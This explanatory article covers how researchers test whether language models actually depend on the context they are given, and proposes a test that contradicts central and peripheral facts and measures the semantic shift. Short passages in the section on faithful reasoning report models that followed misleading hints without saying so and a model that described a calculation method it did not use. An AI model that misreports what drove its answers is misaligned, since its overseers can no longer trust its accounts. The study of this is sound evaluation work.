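# Do language models use the evidence they are given? Testing with contradicted central and peripheral facts

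## What does it mean for a model to use the evidence it is given?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a piece of writing in a plausible way. ChatGPT and similar products let users type requests to such a model in a chat window. The software usually adds other text to the request, such as documents from a search, a customer's case file, a description of the character the model should play, or notes saved from earlier conversations. All the text that reaches the model with a request is its *context*. It is harder than it may seem to find out whether the facts in the context affect what the model writes.

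For example, in April 2025 an academic hospital in the Netherlands tried out a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft the summary of a patient's stay for the discharge letter. According to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), the model received basic details about the patient, the main problem, a list of other problems, coded clinical events, and the clinicians' notes in date order. It received laboratory results only if someone had written them into a note. Its standing instructions were to focus on what mattered clinically and to infer nothing beyond the documentation. Clinicians compared 292 of these summaries with the physicians' own, without knowing which the model had written. Both reviewers would have trusted the model's version in 249 cases and the physician's in 279.

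A model in this position can get facts from the context or from its *parametric knowledge*, which is what it learned in training and can state without a document, such as that metformin is a diabetes drug. The name comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) combined this "parametric memory" with an external one, an index of 21 million short passages from Wikipedia. Their system searched the index for passages close to the question, joined them to the question, and had the model write an answer from the combined text. This is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, now a common way of giving documents to a model. Much of its appeal is that an operator can correct the index without retraining anything.

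That appeal depends on the model writing from the passages, and Lewis and colleagues had already seen a hint that it does not always do so. On one set of real user questions, their system answered correctly in 11.8 per cent of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. They counted this as a strength, which it is for a quiz. It is less welcome when the model is given a patient file, because the reader needs to know what is true of this patient, not of patients in general.

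In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven general practitioners wrote 70 invented patient records, and GPT-4 summarised each. One of its summaries attributed an increase in diabetes medication to "worsening control". The reason in the record was that the patient had tolerated the first dose of metformin, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show how well the diabetes was controlled. Worsening control is a common reason for raising a dose, so the model most likely filled in the typical explanation. This was a single error, and the reviewers noted about as many inaccuracies in the clinicians' summaries (12) as in the model's (11). But if the patient's control really had worsened, the same sentence, produced in the same way, would have been correct, and no reviewer would have marked it.

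### Three things called faithfulness

The word researchers use here is "faithful", and they use it for three different properties.

The most common meaning is that the output agrees with the source text. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes several ways to check this in summarisation: counting the word sequences that the summary and source share, comparing numerical representations of their meaning, extracting the facts from each and matching them, or asking a second language model whether the source supports the summary. The last method tends to come closest to human judgement. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) applies the same idea to each step of a model's written reasoning. A step passes if every claim in it is supported by the supplied documents or follows from them. Among the reasoning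 traces in the test set with at least one failing step, 49.5 per cent still ended in the right answer. Pham, Le and Luu deliberately chose hard cases, so this figure doesn't estimate everyday error, but it shows that a correct final answer guarantees little about the reasoning that led to it. All these methods compare a finished output with its source and look for mismatches.

A stricter meaning is that the output depends on the source, so that a different source would have led to a different output. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues, 2022) requires the content of a text to play a causal part in the answers a model draws from it. One of its test stories is about Cotton, a white kitten who lives in a barn, but not alone. Asked whether Cotton lived alone, a model called XLNet correctly answered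 "no", and it gave the same answer after the researchers deleted the passage that supplied it. Across the older models they tested, this happened in about half of such cases. Cotton is invented, so XLNet is very unlikely to have stored the answer during training. It more probably relied on what is usual in stories of this kind, as GPT-4 may have done with the metformin.

If the text and the model's memory are each enough to produce an answer, the answer can survive the loss of either one, even if the model did use the text the first time. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that evidence had no causal role in an answer that survives its removal. Contradicting the text is a better test than deleting it, because the text then supports a different answer, whereas a deletion lets the model fall back on memory. The same researchers also tested a contradiction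 by rewriting a passage so that Cotton was not white, and accuracy fell by about 20 per cent.

The third meaning concerns the model's account of how it reached its answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such an account faithful if it identifies everything that causally mattered to the answer and correctly describes how those factors fit together. They cite an analysis of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network partly relied on a kind of lookup for sums of roughly that size, but when asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the one.

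A model can rely on a piece of text without acknowledging it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and collected 10,506 answers that matched the hint's wrong choice. In 55.4 per cent of them, words relating to the hint appeared in the model's preliminary reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user. In 11.8 per cent, they appeared in neither. Young used a keyword search, which misses paraphrases, and some of the models may have chosen the wrong option without the hint, but the overall pattern is still clear.

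From here on, "use" means dependence. This distinction matters because most evaluations check whether a model's answer agrees with the evidence, and an answer can agree perfectly without depending on the evidence at all.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a RAG system that is asked for the capital of Germany. The system answers "Berlin" and cites a retrieved document that states this. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have had the answer from training and then searched for a document to support it, which the researchers call post-rationalisation. The answer and citation are the same in both cases, and the citation is correct in both. Wallat and colleagues therefore consider a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it.

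To see how often citations fail this, they copied short phrases from a model's answers into other documents and ran the questions again. The model, Command R+ (2024), cited the altered documents in up to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model and added a control run in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still in the context. The rates in this study were lower, at about 14 per cent on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9 per cent on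 another, and 3 per cent on a set drawn from the wider web. These experiments test only the citations, and the name "Heath Ledger" may well have come from the Ledger article both times.

The better evidence about the answers themselves comes from asking the same question with the decisive fact present and then with it missing. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this with 39 models, all told to use only the supplied text and to reply "I don't know" if it fell short. Every model sometimes gave the correct answer with the fact missing, and in most model families this happened more often as the models got larger. Thirty-five of the 39 were also clearly more prone to answer when they should have declined than to decline when they should have answered. Lucky guesses count as correct answers, so these figures somewhat overstate the role of memory. But an evaluator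 who only compared answers with documents when the fact was present would have passed these models.

A model still needs parametric knowledge. One that had to learn from the file what metformin is would be useless to a doctor. A model goes wrong when it uses general knowledge in place of a particular fact that the file contains.

### A source that contains an error

People often confuse *context-faithfulness* with *factuality*. Context-faithfulness is the degree to which an output follows from the evidence supplied with the request, whether or not that evidence is true. Factuality is the degree to which the output agrees with the world. When the documents are accurate, a good answer has both. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) likewise separates hallucinations, or made-up content, into those that depart from real-world fact and those that depart from the text the model was working from.

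*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests faithfulness to the context separately from factual accuracy by pairing about a thousand school science questions with false documents. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water. The accompanying passage describes wood as magnetic, with details about iron-like compounds in its cells and early shipbuilders who made use of them. Buoyancy is the factual answer, but magnetism is the answer faithful to the passage. The instructions told the models to use only the information provided, so the test counts "wood is magnetic" as correct, although it would be a bad answer from a science tutor.

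When supplied evidence contradicts a model's parametric knowledge, as it does here, researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*. Whether the model follows the evidence or its memory varies with the case. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), which covers 31 models, reports that models tend to favour the memorised answer when they are larger or the subject is better known. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) points out that, on questions of geography, a model may not use the right information even when it is in the context.

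A patient file mostly raises a milder version of the problem. No training text describes this patient, so the file can contradict only the model's expectations about similar patients, not a stored fact. Files also contain errors. If a typing mistake gives an adult's weight as 700 kilograms, the best output is a warning about the weight, rather than a dose calculated from it or a dose for an average adult with no comment. A model that gives this warning has used the file, even though it does not treat the recorded weight as correct.

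### Background or evidence

Suppose a doctor asks a model to recommend an antibiotic for a patient with a chest infection. According to the file, the patient is allergic to penicillin and came to the hospital by bus. The allergy is a *central fact* because the right response depends on whether it is true. The bus is a *peripheral fact* because the right response is the same with or without it. Whether a fact is central depends on the request. If the doctor had asked how the patient might get home, the bus would be central and the allergy peripheral. The distinction is less clear for some requests, such as a request for a summary, where almost anything in the file could be worth mentioning.

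A *corruption* replaces one fact in the file with a fluent sentence that contradicts it and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, one run changes the allergy to "no known drug allergies", and a separate run changes the bus to a taxi. The *semantic shift* is the distance in meaning between the model's outputs before and after the corruption.

One hypothesis is that the context is passive background. It sets the topic and perhaps the vocabulary, but the model otherwise writes what it would have written for any patient with a chest infection. Contradicting a fact should then change the output little, whichever fact it is. The other hypothesis is that the context works as *supplied evidence* ("evidence" for short), meaning statements included because they bear on the request. The output should then change when a fact changes, and it should change more for the allergy than for the bus. The *relevance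 contrast* is the difference between the average shifts for the two kinds of fact. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two outputs from the same file will differ a bit. This ordinary difference is the *noise floor*, the baseline for judging whether a shift is small.

Both hypotheses could be true of the same model for different kinds of input. For example, it could treat a retrieved document as evidence and a persona description as background.

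A model whose output responds more to changes in the file isn't necessarily using the file better. If it recommends a different drug because the file now mentions a taxi instead of a bus, it is not reading carefully. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) wanted a model to give priority to relevant context, then to its own knowledge, and last to irrelevant context. They called putting relevant context ahead of the model's own knowledge controllability, and putting that knowledge ahead of irrelevant context robustness. To illustrate controllability, they used a passage altered to make the musicians Roger Waters and David Gilmour members of the Rolling Stones. A controllable model, asked for their band, follows the passage, but the ordinary models they tried answered "Pink Floyd". To illustrate robustness, they asked how British art had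 survived in Normandy and supplied a passage on how Norman art had survived in Britain. The ordinary models wrongly answered with the stonework and metalwork described in the passage.

So the same models could change their answers too little on one question and too readily on the next. Those models date from 2022, but over-reaction persists. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) starts from the observation that irrelevant content can still reduce a model's support for the correct answer. Wallat and colleagues likewise pair two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the statement should change unless the model reaches it another way. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

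Therefore, neither a large shift after the allergy changes nor a small shift after the bus changes is enough on its own to show that a model uses the evidence. A model that rewrites its answer after every edit would produce the first, and a model that doesn't use the file would produce the second. Both models would have a relevance contrast near zero.

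## How does the test with central and peripheral facts work?

Suppose the council of Aldermere, an invented town, asks a language model whether to build a flood wall and attaches a file about the town. The file includes the river's highest level last spring (5.2 metres), the height of the banks (4.5 metres) and the colour of the town hall (yellow). The river level is a central fact, because the case for a wall would be much weaker if the river had stayed within its banks. The colour of the town hall is a peripheral fact.

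To test whether the model uses the file, a researcher first has it answer the request several times with the file unchanged. She then changes the river level to 3.1 metres, leaves everything else alone, and collects a second set of answers. Next she restores the river level, changes the town hall's colour to green, and collects a third set. She then compares the meaning of the answers across the three sets. If the model uses the file as evidence, its advice should change when the river level changes but stay the same when only the town hall's colour does.

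No single paper introduced this test, and it has no standard benchmark. Researchers developed its parts separately, often for other purposes. The closest published procedure is in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, where Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) measured how much each part of a prompt mattered to a model's answer. They removed one part at a time, ran the model ten times on each version, and counted how often the model gave its original answer. The test described here follows the same cycle of editing, rerunning and comparing, but it sorts the parts by relevance and contradicts them instead of deleting them.

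### Splitting the file into facts

Each corruption should change one fact, so the researcher needs a list of the separate facts in the file. Levy and colleagues used the divisions already in their datasets, removing one item of evidence from a fact-checking problem, one statement from a logic puzzle, or one paragraph from a mathematical word problem. Facts in ordinary documents are harder to separate. The sentence "It peaked at 5.2 metres, the highest level since 1987, and flooded the car park" contains three facts, and a reader who sees only that sentence can't tell what "it" refers to.

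A language model can split sentences into facts. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), the best method first rewrote each sentence to make sense by itself, for example by replacing "it" with "the river", and then divided it into facts. With Gemini 3 Pro, this method scored 81.8 out of 100 against lists of facts that people had written for the same sentences. The score counts shared words, so different phrasing probably explains part of the shortfall. The method seems good enough for a first draft that a person then checks.

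Testing every fact takes many model runs. With $n$ facts and $k$ runs per version, the researcher needs $k(n+1)$ runs, so 20 facts at ten runs each take 210. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) describes a way to reduce the number of runs for a related task, estimating how removing each piece of a prompt would affect the model. The number of runs depends on how much error the researcher accepts, not on how many pieces the prompt has. But the method doesn't cover contradicting facts, and its guarantee assumes that the model has a property called stability. A researcher who wants to contradict facts must still do all the runs or test only a sample of the facts.

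### Deciding which facts are central

The researcher has to label the facts before she sees the outputs. Otherwise she could call any fact that changed the output "central", and the test could never fail.

The easiest way to label facts as central or peripheral is by embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researcher computes an embedding for the request and for each fact, and treats the facts closest to the request as the most relevant. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) used this method to find sentences in a model's reading material related to topics in a political survey. When the model read only those sentences, its stated opinions changed less than when it read the full text. Either the other sentences also affected its opinions, or the method selected the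 wrong sentences.

The second explanation is plausible, because two texts can be about the same subject without one being relevant to the other. If Aldermere's file mentions that a local newspaper ran a poll about flood walls in 1998, the sentence closely resembles the request but should barely affect the advice. A note that the east bank is loose sand resembles the request much less, but could matter more, because the sand might determine whether a wall would stand up.

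People can judge relevance more directly. Chaturvedi and colleagues used stories in which annotators had marked the passage that supplied each answer. But the marked passage is not always the only source of the answer. In one story, a girl says that her father has lost his job and a friend later repeats the news, so a reader can tell who was unemployed even without the marked line. The researchers therefore cut each story off just after the marked passage. Aldermere's file could have the same problem. If it also mentions that 40 houses flooded last spring, a river level of 3.1 metres contradicts that sentence, and a model might reasonably rely on the sentence about the houses instead. A researcher can avoid this by changing both statements or choosing facts that appear only once.

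A model can also rate the facts. In *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), a model reads a question with and without some added text and decides whether the addition would change the right answer. This is close to the definition of a central fact. The prompt oddly uses "Yes" to mean that the added text does *not* affect the answer, so a rater that mixes up the two answers will reverse the label. The rater should be a different model from the one under test. If one model does both jobs, it may overrate the same detail when it labels the facts and when it writes its advice, and the error would then look like good use of evidence.

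Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, avoided the need for judgement by generating problems from a known chain of inference. A problem might state that things of one kind normally have a certain property and that things with this property normally have another, then ask whether a particular thing has the last property in the chain. A new fact about a link in the chain can change the answer, while one about a property outside the chain is irrelevant by construction. A program works out the correct answer after each new fact. The names are made-up words such as "Kitylu" and "Atool", so the model can't answer from memory.

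According to Sadhu and colleagues, an ideal reasoner revises a conclusion when, and only when, new evidence changes the structure of the inference. The test with central and peripheral facts applies the same standard to ordinary documents, where that structure is usually less clear.

### Writing a corruption

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) gives examples of three common edits. An *entity swap* replaces a name with another of the same type, so that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, Spain. A *number swap* changes a quantity, such as "over 13,000 miles" to "over 3,000 miles". A *negation* reverses the statement, so that Barack Obama "was never" the 44th President. A researcher can also use *deletion*, which removes the fact without replacing it.

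Deletion is a weaker test than contradiction, and it may also measure a different skill. Chaturvedi and colleagues trained their models to answer "unknown" when the supporting passage was missing. After this training, the models still gave the old answer in about 6 per cent of such cases, down from about half. Yet the training made no significant difference to how well they handled contradictions, where the fact had been changed instead of removed.

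Negation is easy to automate, but the results are hard to interpret. In Fasolino's experiment, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B repeated the false name or number in 15.2 per cent of its answers after a swap, but repeated the false negation in only 1.1 per cent of its answers after a negation. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since a swapped-in name such as "Madrid" is easier to detect in an answer than a denial in the model's own words.

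Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, also found that negation had little effect. For a question about when the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, last won their division, they changed the evidence to say that the 1995 Bills did not win it. Across questions where they had negated every supporting sentence, their system still gave the original answer 71 per cent of the time. Unlike this kind of negation, which only rules out the old answer, a swap to 1936 supplies a new one, so the researcher can see whether the model follows it.

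A yes-or-no question is different because the model can always give the opposite answer. This may be why the models that Chaturvedi and colleagues tested generally switched their answers when the edit only added or removed a "not". The models had more trouble when the contradiction was less obvious. For example, in a story about a break-in, an official had said that someone apparently kicked in a door. The researchers rewrote this so that the door was open and the killers might have been invited in. Only 72 of their 275 edits to one set of stories added or removed "no" or "not", partly because a crude insertion can disrupt the text, and the model might then react to the disruption rather than the meaning.

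A valid corruption has to meet three conditions. It must change the proposition, keep the type and form of the original, and remain plausible.

The first condition excludes paraphrases, such as replacing "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", which changes the words but not the person. For a central fact, the change must also be large enough to affect the right response. If the researcher changes the reported level of Aldermere's river from 5.2 to 4.9 metres, the sentence becomes false, but the river is still above its 4.5-metre banks, so a model can correctly give the same advice. At 3.1 metres, the river stays within its banks, so the right advice changes.

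Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, measured the effect of replacing a name with one of a different type. One passage described Saint Peter guarding the gates of heaven. Replacing him with a random name of another type could put the United Nations at the gates. Human readers judged only 16 per cent of such replacements grammatical in context, compared with 84 per cent when the replacement was of the same type. If a model ignores the United Nations in this passage, the reason may be that the edited text makes no sense.

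A replacement of the same type can still be implausible. Another of their edits replaced Saint Peter with the fashion designer Mary Quant at the gates of heaven. Both are people and the sentence is grammatical, but few readers would believe it. To avoid this problem, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, had GPT-4 rewrite the words that contained the answer while keeping the form of the sentence, and then checked by hand that the new answer was of the right type and plausible on its face. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) warns that letting a model rewrite without constraints often produces irrelevant or unnatural edits.

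The same paper criticises tests that vary only one thing at a time, because they can miss how facts combine. The criticism applies to Aldermere, where the river level matters only in relation to the height of the banks. Raising the banks to 6 metres would weaken the case for a wall just as lowering the river would. Corrupting single facts is a reasonable place to start, but to find such combinations the researcher would need to corrupt facts in pairs, and 20 facts make 190 pairs.

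The central and peripheral edits should also be of similar size. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) reworded descriptions of patients, trying to keep the meaning the same, and asked a model whether each patient could manage at home. The model changed its answer in about 6 per cent of cases when the rewording affected 5 per cent of the text, and in about 14 per cent when it affected 60 per cent. If the researcher rewrites a whole paragraph about the river but changes only one word about the town hall, some of the difference in the outputs will come from the amount of new text. In Aldermere's file, she can swap one number and one colour. If she uses a script, she needs to check that it made the edit, because a number swap does nothing to a sentence without a number.

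### Rerunning the model

Outputs can vary even when the prompt is not edited, and how much they vary depends on the task. When Fasolino ran pairs of identical prompts with the randomness set low, the two answers, which were short answers to factual questions, matched word for word in 88.4 per cent of cases. Longer outputs, such as two pages of advice about a flood wall, would almost never match.

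Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that one answer from before the edit and one from after it are not enough, because the two could differ by chance. Their method takes several outputs from each version of the prompt and compares two groups of similarity scores. The first group comes from pairs of outputs from the original prompt, and the second from pairs with one output from each version. If the edit had no effect, the two groups should look alike.

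Rauba and colleagues use a permutation test to decide whether the two sets of outputs differ by more than chance. They pool all the outputs, ignoring which prompt each came from, then repeatedly split the pool at random into halves and compare the halves in the same way. If $c$ of $B$ random splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1+c)/(1+B)$. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. The test reuses the same outputs, so it needs no further model runs.

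Levy and colleagues also kept only prompts on which the model gave the same answer in at least 70 per cent of its original runs. This makes the effect of an edit easier to see, but it leaves out the cases in which the model was least sure, where a change in the evidence might matter most.

### Calculating the contrast

The formulas use a distance $d$ between two texts, which is 0 when they mean the same thing and grows as their meanings diverge. There are several ways to compute $d$, and the choice can affect the result.

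Let $y_1, \ldots, y_k$ be the outputs from the original file, and $y^{(i)}_1, \ldots, y^{(i)}_k$ the outputs after the researcher corrupts fact $i$. The semantic shift for fact $i$ is the average distance between an output from the original file and an output from the corrupted one:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{a=1}^{k}\sum_{b=1}^{k} d\left(y_a,\, y^{(i)}_b\right)$$

The noise floor is the average distance between two different outputs from the original file:

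$$N = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{a<b} d\left(y_a,\, y_b\right)$$

If $C$ is the set of central facts that the researcher corrupted and $P$ the set of peripheral ones, the relevance contrast is the difference between their average shifts:

$$R = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} S_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} S_j$$

The last formula omits the noise floor $N$ because random variation raises both averages by roughly the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it. The researcher still needs $N$ to judge whether either shift is large. She should also measure how much the outputs from each corrupted file vary among themselves, because a corruption might raise the shift by making the model's advice less consistent without changing its typical recommendation.

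With ten outputs from each version of Aldermere's file, the noise floor is an average over 45 pairs and each shift an average over 100. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Comparison | Average distance | Above the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| Original file, run again (noise floor) | 0.08 | – |
| Town hall changed from yellow to green | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| River level changed from 5.2 to 3.1 metres | 0.31 | 0.23 |

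The relevance contrast is 0.31 − 0.10 = 0.21. Changing the river level made a clear difference, while changing the colour of the town hall made barely more difference than running the model again.

The ratio of the two shifts can mislead because it depends heavily on whether the researcher subtracts the noise floor. The raw ratio is 0.31 / 0.10, which suggests that the model reacted 3.1 times as much to the river. But both shifts include random variation, and after the researcher subtracts the noise floor from each, the ratio is 0.23 / 0.02, or 11.5.

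The larger figure is also very unstable because it comes from dividing by a tiny number. If the peripheral shift had been 0.09 instead of 0.10, the ratio after subtraction would have doubled to 23, while the contrast would have risen only from 0.21 to 0.22. If the peripheral shift had equalled the noise floor, the ratio would have been undefined. It is better to report the contrast together with the two shifts and the noise floor.

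A real study would average over many facts in many files. More runs on Aldermere's file give a more precise result for Aldermere, but they show little about how the model treats other towns. Fasolino had a similar problem with a set of 49 questions, only 37 of them distinct. He based his margins of error on the 37, since a repeated question is not independent evidence.

### Why the peripheral facts are needed

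The researcher needs to test the town hall as well as the river, because a shift for the river that exceeds the noise floor could be a reaction to any change in the text. Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 919 medical exam questions. The model changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1 per cent when they merely reworded a sentence. The first figure alone is therefore weak evidence that the model paid attention to gender.

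They also tested 24 combinations of edit, task and model, and 14 showed an effect larger than the model's ordinary variation between runs. Twelve of those 14 effects could not be distinguished from the effect of a rewording of similar size. An effect larger than ordinary variation may therefore mean only that the model reacts to edits in general. Corrupting a peripheral fact helps to rule this out, because it is also an edit to the file.

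To check their method, Yang and colleagues ran a small version of the full test, in which they asked a model, "Is this patient male?" Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer in 87 per cent of cases. Making the patient a year older had little or no effect beyond that of a rewording. Gender was central to this question and age was peripheral, and the model treated them accordingly. Because the question was very easy, the result is better evidence about the method than about how models handle real files.

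The researcher in Aldermere could add her own rewording, such as changing "the river peaked at 5.2 metres" to "the river's highest level was 5.2 metres". If this produces a shift of about 0.10, she can be more confident that the 0.31 shift comes from the new river level and not just from changing the wording of an important sentence.

### Four possible results

In the table below, a small shift is one close to the noise floor.

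| Central shift | Peripheral shift | Relevance contrast | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Near zero | The file is passive background. The council gets much the same advice whatever the river did. |
| Large | Small | Positive | The model uses the file as evidence and distinguishes facts that matter from facts that don't. |
| Large | Large | Near zero, if the shifts are similar | The model reacts to edits in general. Its advice depends on the file, but not selectively. |
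| Small | Large | Negative | The model's sensitivity is misplaced. Irrelevant details change its advice more than relevant ones. |

Each pattern can have another cause. Both shifts might be small because the file supports the same advice in another way, such as through the sentence about the 40 flooded houses. The contrast might be negative because the researcher mislabelled the facts. She might have counted the town's population as peripheral, although it affects how many people a wall would protect and how much the town can pay.

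The contrast alone also can't distinguish a model with shifts of 0.31 and 0.10 from one with shifts of 0.71 and 0.50, although the second changes much of its advice when only a peripheral fact changes, such as the color of the town hall. And since the shifts measure the size of a change but not its direction, even a large central shift with a small peripheral one doesn't prove that the model reasoned well. A model that recommended a *taller* wall after the river level fell would produce the same pattern, so someone needs to read at least a sample of the outputs.

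### Where the test comes from

The oldest part of the test comes from research on explanations. Suppose a program classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that supposedly led to this decision. Researchers can check the explanation by erasing those words and seeing whether the decision changes. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for such explanations, cites such studies from as early as 2016.

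*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes the benchmark's two measures. *Comprehensiveness* is the change in the program's confidence when someone removes the highlighted words. *Sufficiency* is the change when someone keeps only those words. A good explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. This resembles the contrast between central and peripheral facts, since the decision should depend only on the highlighted words. However, these measures are used to grade the explanation, while in the test described here, the researcher decides which facts matter and grades the model.

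Researchers now apply the same idea to the context of language models under the name *leave-one-out attribution*. In the version that *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes, the score for one unit of context $c_i$ is

$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C, X) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}, X)$$

where $Y$ is the model's response, $X$ the request and $C$ the whole context. The score is high if the response becomes much less likely without that unit. Levy and colleagues use a simpler version that needs only the model's final answers. If the model gives a certain answer in 90 per cent of runs with the full prompt and in 30 per cent after they remove a segment, the segment scores (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9, or about 0.67. Both scores measure how far the model abandons its original response, but not what it would write instead.

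Longpre and colleagues introduced contradictions to this kind of test in 2021. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name, date or number. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the country had fought in the First World War. The researchers summarised such results with a *memorisation ratio*, $p_o / (p_o + p_s)$, where $p_o$ is how often the model gave the original answer and $p_s$ how often it gave the substitute. On questions similar to those in its training, this ratio rose from below 15 per cent for the smallest model to at least 50 per cent for much larger ones. The study changed only central facts, so it could show that the models relied too much on memory, but not whether they would also react to irrelevant changes.

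A year later, Chen and colleagues found that much of this reliance on memory depended on how the models had been trained. A model trained with one retrieved passage per question had often been given passages without the answer, which encouraged answering from memory. When they used a model trained with 100 passages per question and replaced the answer in every passage that contained it, the memorisation ratio was only 3.6 per cent on one set of questions and 8.5 per cent on another.

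They then altered only some of the passages. When they changed a random quarter of those containing the answer, the model changed its answer in 8 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent when they changed the quarter of those passages ranked most relevant. One of their rankings used the model's own attention scores, which makes the result partly circular, because passages that the model attends to are likely to affect its answer. But ranking the passages by the search system's scores had a similar effect. This is the closest of the early experiments to the full test, but every passage they altered contained the answer, so they compared stronger evidence with weaker evidence and did not test truly peripheral facts.

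Chaturvedi and colleagues, also in 2022, likewise deleted or contradicted only the passages that supplied the answers. The answers in these early studies were short, so a program could compare them with the expected ones letter by letter, though this was not always reliable. In an example from Longpre and colleagues, the original answer was "the Houston Astros" and the model answered "the astros", which the program counted as neither the original nor the substitute. Exact matching does not work for two pages of advice about a flood wall, so the researcher needs a way to measure how far apart two texts are in meaning.

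## How is a change in meaning measured?

Suppose the language model advises Aldermere to build a flood wall. After the researcher lowers the river level in the file, the model writes the same two pages, except that the council should now *not* build the wall. In another run on the unchanged file, it recommends the wall again, but in different words and a different order. A good distance $d$ would be large between the two outputs that disagree about the wall and close to zero between the two that agree. Some widely used measures instead give the larger distance to the pair that agrees.

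### Distance between embeddings

The cheapest measure uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts. If $u$ and $v$ are the embeddings of two outputs, the distance between them is

$$d = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. This measure detects a change of subject well. For example, the distance would increase sharply if the advice changed from flood walls to school buses. The measure is much worse at detecting one changed fact in an otherwise unchanged text.

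Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested whether embedding models track facts, using a benchmark called FOF-Bench. Adeola took short passages from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, everyday stories and reasoning exercises, and had a language model write two versions of each. One version kept every fact but changed the style, and was usually much longer. The other kept nearly all the wording but changed one fact. For example, a passage about charged particles moving outside a magnesium surface was changed to say beryllium. An embedding model that tracked facts would place the restyled version closer to the original than the version with the changed fact.

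On 8,327 test passages, a small embedding model, F2LLM-v2-80M, placed the altered version closer to the original than the restyled one in 99.58 per cent of cases. The average similarity to the original was 0.99 for the altered version and 0.83 for the restyled one. Adeola then trained the model further on 66,610 other passages, with an objective that favoured the restyled version. The gap between the two similarities shifted in favour of the restyled version in 98.5 per cent of test cases, and the averages became 0.95 for the altered version and 0.98 for the restyled one. Yet the model placed the restyled version closer in only 29.37 per cent of cases, up from 0.42 per cent. The restyled version had the higher average because it was closer by a wide margin in that minority of cases.

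The extra training also made some scores worse. The new model gave low scores to texts that only left something out. Experts had rated one summary of a football article fully accurate, but its similarity to the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45. Another summary made false claims about a Liverpool player, and its similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.89, apparently because it named the right people. This model could therefore score advice to Aldermere as different because it skipped a minor detail.

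These results show how style could distort the test with central and peripheral facts. With the original F2LLM model, altering a fact produced an average distance of 0.008, while restyling the passage produced 0.173, about 20 times as much. If lowering the river level reverses the verdict but leaves the style unchanged, the central shift will be tiny, and the researcher may conclude that the file is passive background. If changing the town hall's colour happens to make the same advice chattier, the peripheral shift will be large. The relevance contrast could then be negative for a model that used the evidence correctly.

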